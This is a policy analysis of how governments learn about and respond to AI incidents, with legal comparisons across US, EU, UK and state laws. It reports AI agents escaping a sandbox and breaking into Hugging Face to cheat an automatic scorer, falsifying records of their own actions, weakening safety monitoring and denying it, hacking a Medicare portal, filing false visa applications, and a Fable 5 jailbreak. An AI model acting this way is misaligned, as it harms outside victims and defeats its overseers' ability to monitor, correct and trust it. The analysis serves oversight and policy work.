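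The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

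OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent test and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI notified Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing the agency's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. It described the weakness in the server and offered a briefing.

The government lost time too. Services Australia's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and began testing the claim only after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness existed. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

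Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*). Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*) reported that he also complained to Sam Altman and that three other government systems might have been compromised.

A deadline would have helped with part of this delay. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, and Europe's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach on 17 August. Even California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

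But California's law probably did not apply, because the breach caused no known injury or catastrophic damage and the published account does not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The incident fits Europe's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better, but a report under the code goes to European authorities. None of the four laws requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its model has broken into that government's systems. Australia plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027.

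These deadlines also would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, since they all start once the developer has some knowledge of the incident. The European code asks signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, social media and incident databases, but these would not have revealed an intrusion that nobody outside OpenAI had noticed.

### Anthropic's false visa applications

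Anthropic reported its own incidents faster but took longer to discover at least one of them. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a model that the company was testing used the public form on the State Department's website to submit one false application for a temporary US visa in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October. An official said that the department had not processed any of the applications and that the model had not hacked its systems.

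Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 9 October Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents, including this one, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

| Incident | Time to discover | Time from discovery to telling the affected agency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
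| One visa application, May | About four to five months | About one to two and a half weeks |
| 19 visa applications, August | About three to nine weeks | About one to two and a half weeks |

The figures for Anthropic are ranges because the exact dates of the applications and their discovery are not public. They still suggest that most of the delay over the May application came before Anthropic knew about it, so a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by two weeks at most.

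The visa applications would almost certainly fall outside all three state laws, because they injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. They don't fit easily into the European code's categories either. The State Department could therefore learn that a model had been filing false applications only if the developer chose to tell it or the department noticed itself.

### The White House statement of 9 October

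The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose co-chairs include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary, responded on 9 October with a much broader demand. It declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and act quickly to repair the harm. Disclosure and repair, it said, were a national security obligation and "not optional". The task force also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone harmed.

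Read literally, the demand covers every incident, including the visa applications and the false police tip, because it sets no minimum level of harm or computing power. But the task force did not define an incident, give a time limit for "immediately" or name an office to receive the reports.

The statement warned that the government would not tolerate delayed notification, but it also did not make clear what the penalties or means of enforcement would be, as Curi and colleagues pointed out. It cited no statute or regulation as its legal basis. The only agreement it mentioned was a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the voluntary White House Accord.

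A formal federal rule could have more effect, because all three state laws let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois would also require that standard to include independent audits. The October statement is too vague to qualify, since a state could not compare the statement's deadline or definition of an incident with its own.

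### The cryptography findings

Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about a discovery before announcing it publicly. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, they said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

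Telling the government first gave officials time to prepare. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer encryption standards. The United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery.

No state reporting duty clearly covers a finding like this, because a dangerous discovery that has harmed nobody is not in itself a critical safety incident. The companies also had less reason to hesitate than OpenAI did over Medicare, because they were reporting a weakness in other people's systems, while OpenAI had to admit that its own agent had broken into a government website.

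The case also shows a problem with the task force's demand for openness towards the public, because publishing the methods in full could have helped attackers before governments and companies had changed their encryption. Anthropic had no comparable security reason to delay telling the agencies affected by the visa applications, which had already stopped.

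## Where a company decision becomes a government matter

A developer that reports an incident on time still decides what to do about the model. Governments and developers have not agreed on when that decision should pass to a government. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The study, written for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The study also found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are most useful.

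A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's staff had to judge several warnings without any such threshold to guide them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models have. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with the normal safeguards, played a smaller part.

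OpenAI had several chances to stop before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen the message board and the unapproved internet access. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

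By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to some of them and copied some private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the research nonprofit and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. METR's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, so the best evidence of who decided what inside the company is OpenAI's own account.

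Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack and staff then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The attack had also weakened on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, when it still did not know whose model was responsible.

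OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's own research systems, and they began stopping the tests, 22 days after the on-call staff had let the June run continue. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, apart from one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

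Law enforcement first heard of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which had reported it by 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) identified the agency as the FBI. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

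It is less clear when OpenAI itself told officials. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in September that OpenAI's reply to his questions did not name any agency. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked the company for a briefing in a letter dated 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). None of these accounts describes an official taking part in the decisions to continue in June, restart on 7 July or stop on 19 July.

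### Six possible tests

Harm to outsiders is the most obvious reason for a government to step in. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls the break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and nobody at OpenAI had the authority to accept the risk on its behalf. But a government that waits for harm acts late, and it may not know at first which company's model to stop. Police and courts also deal with most of the harm companies do to outsiders without taking over the companies' decisions. A law could set a minimum level of harm to exclude small cases, but a higher minimum would make the government wait longer to act.

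Another possible test is whether the incident affects public systems or critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Governments already have responsibilities for these systems and often know better than a developer which failures would spread. This could justify acting while the damage is still small. But where damage occurs is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. The Medicare breach involved a government website but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patients' records. A model that helped someone design a pathogen might not affect any public system until people fell ill. Hugging Face is a private company, yet AI developers around the world get models and data from it.

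An escape may also mean that the developer's controls have failed. The argument for leaving the decision with the developer depends largely on how well the developer knows the model and can contain it, and an escape casts doubt on both. A government could act on this test before anyone is hurt. Acting early matters because, as Somani and colleagues warn, containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

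Small failures of control are common. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a common problem in training and testing. An agency that took charge each time would have far too many cases, and its officials would still understand the model less well than the developer's engineers. The developer is often the only one who knows about a failure, and it would have less reason to look for failures if reporting one meant losing the power to decide whether to stop the model.

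A conflict of interest is harder to observe. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. Executives with a release date to meet are poorly placed to judge whether a test should stop. Fama and Jensen give a similar reason for having different people propose and approve a decision.

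A developer's commercial interest in its model isn't enough to justify a government takeover of the decision. Every developer has that interest, so governments would end up making every decision, including ones like the GPT-4o rollback that companies can handle themselves. Officials can have conflicts of interest too. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has contracts with many of the largest AI companies, so it may want a model to keep running. A conflict of interest is a better reason to have an outsider approve the restart, when there is time to choose someone with no stake in the outcome.

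Some dangers call for several developers to act together. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and its pause does little for safety if they keep running similar models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

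A government can bind every developer in its territory at once, which no company can do. But governments usually need months to agree on a binding policy, and an incident may be over in hours. They also have little control over foreign developers or over models that people have already downloaded. Companies can coordinate without a government order. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that legislators from California, New York and Illinois had asked the companies themselves to agree on an industry-wide pact.

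Finally, stopping the model might disrupt essential services. A developer may know its customers but not the hospitals or power companies that depend on those customers' products. Officials are better placed to identify them and arrange backups. But if the developer had to wait for officials to decide, the most widely used models would be the slowest to stop, and the harm could continue in the meantime. The risk of disruption is a good reason to consult the government and agree on backups in advance, but a weaker reason to let the government decide, unless the developer wants to withdraw a model that the public cannot safely do without.

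The Hugging Face case met these tests at very different times, and never met some of them:

| Test | When the case met it |
|---|---|
| Harm reaches outsiders | By 9 July, when an agent broke into an application that another company's customer was running; 11 July for Hugging Face itself |
| Public systems or critical infrastructure | Not clearly at any point |
| The developer's controls have failed | By 26 May, when agents got unapproved internet access |
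| The developer's interests conflict with the public's | Throughout |
| Several developers must act together | Arguably from about the end of July |
| Stopping would disrupt essential services | Never, because only a few OpenAI staff used the research model |

Only the failure of controls could have given a government a specific reason to act before outsiders suffered serious harm, and OpenAI would have had to report it. Different thresholds could also lead to different degrees of government involvement. A first failure of control might require the developer to tell the government, and a second might require it to get the government's consent before restarting. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed an official's agreement to resume its tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

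An official might well have agreed, since OpenAI's own response leaders did not yet understand the message board's significance and an outsider would probably have known less. But the company would have had to explain why agents had taken over one of its internal services, and the team that had seen the message board in May might have come forward.

### How four legal texts draw the line

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Any one of these would qualify:

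- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

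All four count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. The bill covers models whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year.

Of these, only unintended conduct has to cause harm. The bill's examples of a loss of control include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission, undermines monitoring or gets unauthorised access to its weights. These are only examples, so the definition could also cover a coding agent that cheats on a routine task. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

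In California's SB 53, the definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York and Illinois largely share, depends much more on harm. Before anyone has suffered harm, only deception of the developer counts, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. If a model tampered with its developer's monitoring and did no further damage, the developer would probably not have to report the tampering.

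The threshold for reporting an incident should be lower than the threshold for a shutdown order, because a government would normally want to hear about more incidents than it acts on. The United States could end up with the reverse if Congress passed the bill as written, because the federal government could order a shutdown over concealment or a loss of control that a developer would not have to report to California. The bill has its own reporting rule, but it gives the developer 15 days to report.

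In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed shutdown powers in amendment NC12 to a cybersecurity bill, with support from members of several parties. According to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. The powers would apply in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

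- a relevant network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. A minister could therefore act before anyone died. It would not matter whether the model had acted by itself or at a human attacker's direction. But the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, which would exclude most models that companies use only internally.

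### The definitions applied to four cases

Four incidents from 2026 show how differently these definitions work. They include the break-in at Hugging Face, the jailbreak that led to the June order against Claude Fable 5, and a series of false visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted during testing. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent, and the table assumes that this one did not itself cause deaths or large-scale damage.

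The remaining case became public on 20 October. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | California's SB 53 | EU serious incident | UK amendment NC12 (proposed) |
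|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, unless the testing exclusion applies | No, according to the state, though the deception clause is arguable | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers the models | Unlikely; no clear catastrophic risk |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Arguable; the model served a goal its developer did not intend | No | Probably not | No, unless it led to a compromise with catastrophic risk |
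| False visa applications | Arguable, but the testing exclusion may apply | Almost certainly not | Hard to fit into any category | No |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | Yes, if it happened outside structured testing | Possibly, if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not | No |

None of the definitions clearly covers the Fable 5 jailbreak, the only one of these cases in which a government took a model offline. They deal mostly with harm that has already occurred or with a model that defies its developer, whereas a jailbreak is a weakness that a person could use to cause harm later. NC12 covers human attackers, but only once they have compromised a network. A legislature that wanted to allow orders like the one against Fable 5 would have to add a clause on failed safeguards.

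The weakened monitoring is the case that best fits the AI Kill Switch Act, although it may have caused no harm outside OpenAI. Covering such a case is defensible because a developer needs its monitoring to detect more serious problems. But the case would be a weak basis for shutting down a model that millions of people use, and the bill would allow milder measures, such as suspending the accounts or patterns of use that pose the risk.

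California's position that the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported is open to challenge. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law, SB 53, was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to KQED, SB 53 requires a report only when there is death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

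But the clause on deception does not require injury, and it excludes only tests designed to provoke that deception, whereas ExploitGym was a test of hacking. METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, they had succeeded in places. California could have treated this as deception of the developer.

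There are two good arguments that the incident was not reportable. METR described the falsification as small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which may not count as the developer's "controls or monitoring". The state would also have had to find a materially higher catastrophic risk, though that finding is easier to defend because OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Even with a report, the state could not have ordered OpenAI to stop anything.

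Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The Next Web reported that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

### When a test stops being a test

The testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act has a sound purpose, because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to measure it and would do this less often if each success could lead to a shutdown order. KQED reported that in April a researcher had asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then reached the wider internet without being asked. A law that treated the requested escape as an emergency would punish the company for running a useful test. The case for excluding the internet access is weaker, because the researcher had not requested it.

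In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion applied. The agents were taking part in an evaluation throughout, and everything they did was an attempt to pass it. The bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", but does not define the second phrase. It also contains no provision that a test ends when a model leaves its sandbox.

The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the opposite reading. It covers structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. Once the agents had reached the open internet, the environment was no longer controlled, and Hugging Face's servers were real, not simulated. A court could read "other structured testing" the same way, since a test that includes breaking into an unsuspecting company is no longer structured. This is the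 better reading, because otherwise a developer could avoid an order over almost any internal incident by showing that a test was under way. But a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to argue the opposite, and the bill's wording is loose enough to allow that argument.

The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, when the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems and three days before anyone announced the break-in. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill ten days later as a response to models that escape control, so they presumably wanted it to cover this incident. They apparently drafted the exclusion before they knew about it.

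Some of the earlier events would probably fall outside the exclusion however it is interpreted. The agents that first used the message board in May were in training runs, and training a model is not the same as testing it. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one such run. If training does not count as structured testing, the Secretary of Homeland Security could have treated the unapproved internet access of 26 May as a loss of control, six weeks before the break-in, but only if someone had told the Secretary about it.

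These measures may also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. The bill defines a covered company as one that makes its technology available to others and earns revenue from it. OpenAI qualifies because of its commercial models, but nobody outside the company could use the research model that led the attack, and a lawyer could argue that the bill applies only to the technology a company sells. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and Britain's NC12 is limited to systems that many people or essential services can use. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in might bring the incident within such rules, but an incident that involved only unreleased models could fall outside all of them.

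Congress could narrow the exclusion so that it protects a test only while the model stays within systems that the tester owns or has permission to use. Under that rule, the Hugging Face case would have become a covered incident no later than 9 July, when an agent broke into an application belonging to another company's customer. The rule would also cover much smaller lapses. Rep. Casar's office noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed two unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests, in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services although their task did not require it. Such lapses are a good reason for a developer or testing body to notify the government, but on their own they would rarely justify an order to shut down a model.

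## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. It had no emergency AI law, so it relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) called this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

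Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

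### From launch to shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

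That article and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supply most of the known times for Friday 12 June:

| Eastern Time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model | An official, to Axios |
| 1 pm | The government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
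| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Accounts differ on whether the 90-minute deadline came with the 1 pm call or with the letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. Earlier reporting ties it to the call, which means it had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. The company then needed just over four and a half hours to shut off access.

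Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that President Trump directed the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick told Amodei that the company had to resolve the problem fast and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Amodei called back that night, after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal.

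### Did officials first ask for a voluntary withdrawal?

Both sides say officials asked Anthropic to take the model down before ordering it to do anything. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the export controls (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The source denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

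The dispute is therefore about when the talks began, how much officials explained and whether Anthropic refused. The two versions may partly describe the same conversation. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. It may have believed it was discussing the evidence, while officials who wanted the model down within 90 minutes may have taken the argument as a refusal.

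The request was also not very voluntary. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over who had access to Mythos. Anthropic would therefore have known that officials might turn the request into an order.

It is also unclear what the government had agreed to before the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. A source close to the company had earlier claimed only that Anthropic notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Officials who don't object to a launch have not necessarily consented to it, and the company and the government could easily have understood those conversations differently.

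In a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concerns, whether it had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether it had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### How export law reached a model on American servers

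The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company exports sensitive civilian technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules. The bureau can send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

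The government never published its letter to Anthropic, so lawyers at first had to infer the legal basis. Just Security thought the 2018 Act the most likely source because Lutnick had reportedly issued the order. Bloomberg then published a leaked copy on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in it:

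- a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

To apply these provisions to Fable 5, Commerce had to treat the model as controlled technology and remote use of it as an export. It also relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, would count as an export to India. News Times (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any such transfer and threatened criminal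 and civil penalties if it did not comply.

The weakest step is treating remote use as an export. A customer sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three Bureau opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. All three were still on the Bureau's website. Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the Bureau lacked it.

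Commerce has not published its reasoning on this point, so its best argument also has to be inferred. An essay in the Harvard Law Review predicts that it will rely on distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. If enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, giving access to the model may amount to handing over the technology. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies use distillation. But the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering a program from its object code, the version that a computer runs. That is laborious but possible, yet the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

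The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something the rules already restrict. This avoids the problem of remote access because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any dangerous answers or the restricted items they would help to make.

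The order was also much broader than its stated purpose. The military-intelligence rule concerns a limited set of countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allies such as Britain. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such broad coverage, although it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

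### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order allowed American citizens and lawful residents to keep using both models, but Anthropic cut them off because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Checking users' passports at login would not have been enough to comply with the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many companies build such models into their own software. A coding tool or sales platform may automatically send the model requests on behalf of employees whom Anthropic cannot identify. If one of those employees was a foreign national, answering the request could have broken the order.

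*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the possibility that a complete shutdown also served a political purpose for Anthropic. Even if it did, Lutnick's reply to Amodei makes it hard to argue that the company shut off more than the government wanted.

The order also applied inside Anthropic. The company's foreign employees lost the right to use the two models, which Axios reported many of its foreign-born workers needed. The order gave the government some power over internal deployment, which several of the laws and bills on AI incidents barely cover. But it did not stop American employees from using the models or Anthropic from training new ones.

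Export control is an unreliable way to stop a dangerous model. It restricts who may use the model, and it caused a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could comply with the next order by blocking foreigners while still serving Americans, including any criminals among them. If the model were misbehaving, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, restricting users by nationality would do little to contain it.

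Customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Mythos 5 was harder to replace for the Glasswing partners, who had been using it to defend their systems.

### Two accounts of the danger

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities through Fable 5. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the threat and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

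In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any faults. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. The company called this a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a specific behaviour. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and be much more dangerous. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks.

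Anthropic later tested its claim that the same abilities were available in other models. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

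Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's tests were specific, and the government has published nothing to support the claim that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full abilities. Still, Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. Officials could also reasonably have worried about what the flaw implied. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos set. On that view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is more alarming than the same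 flaw in a weaker model's, because a better technique might later use it to get more out of the model.

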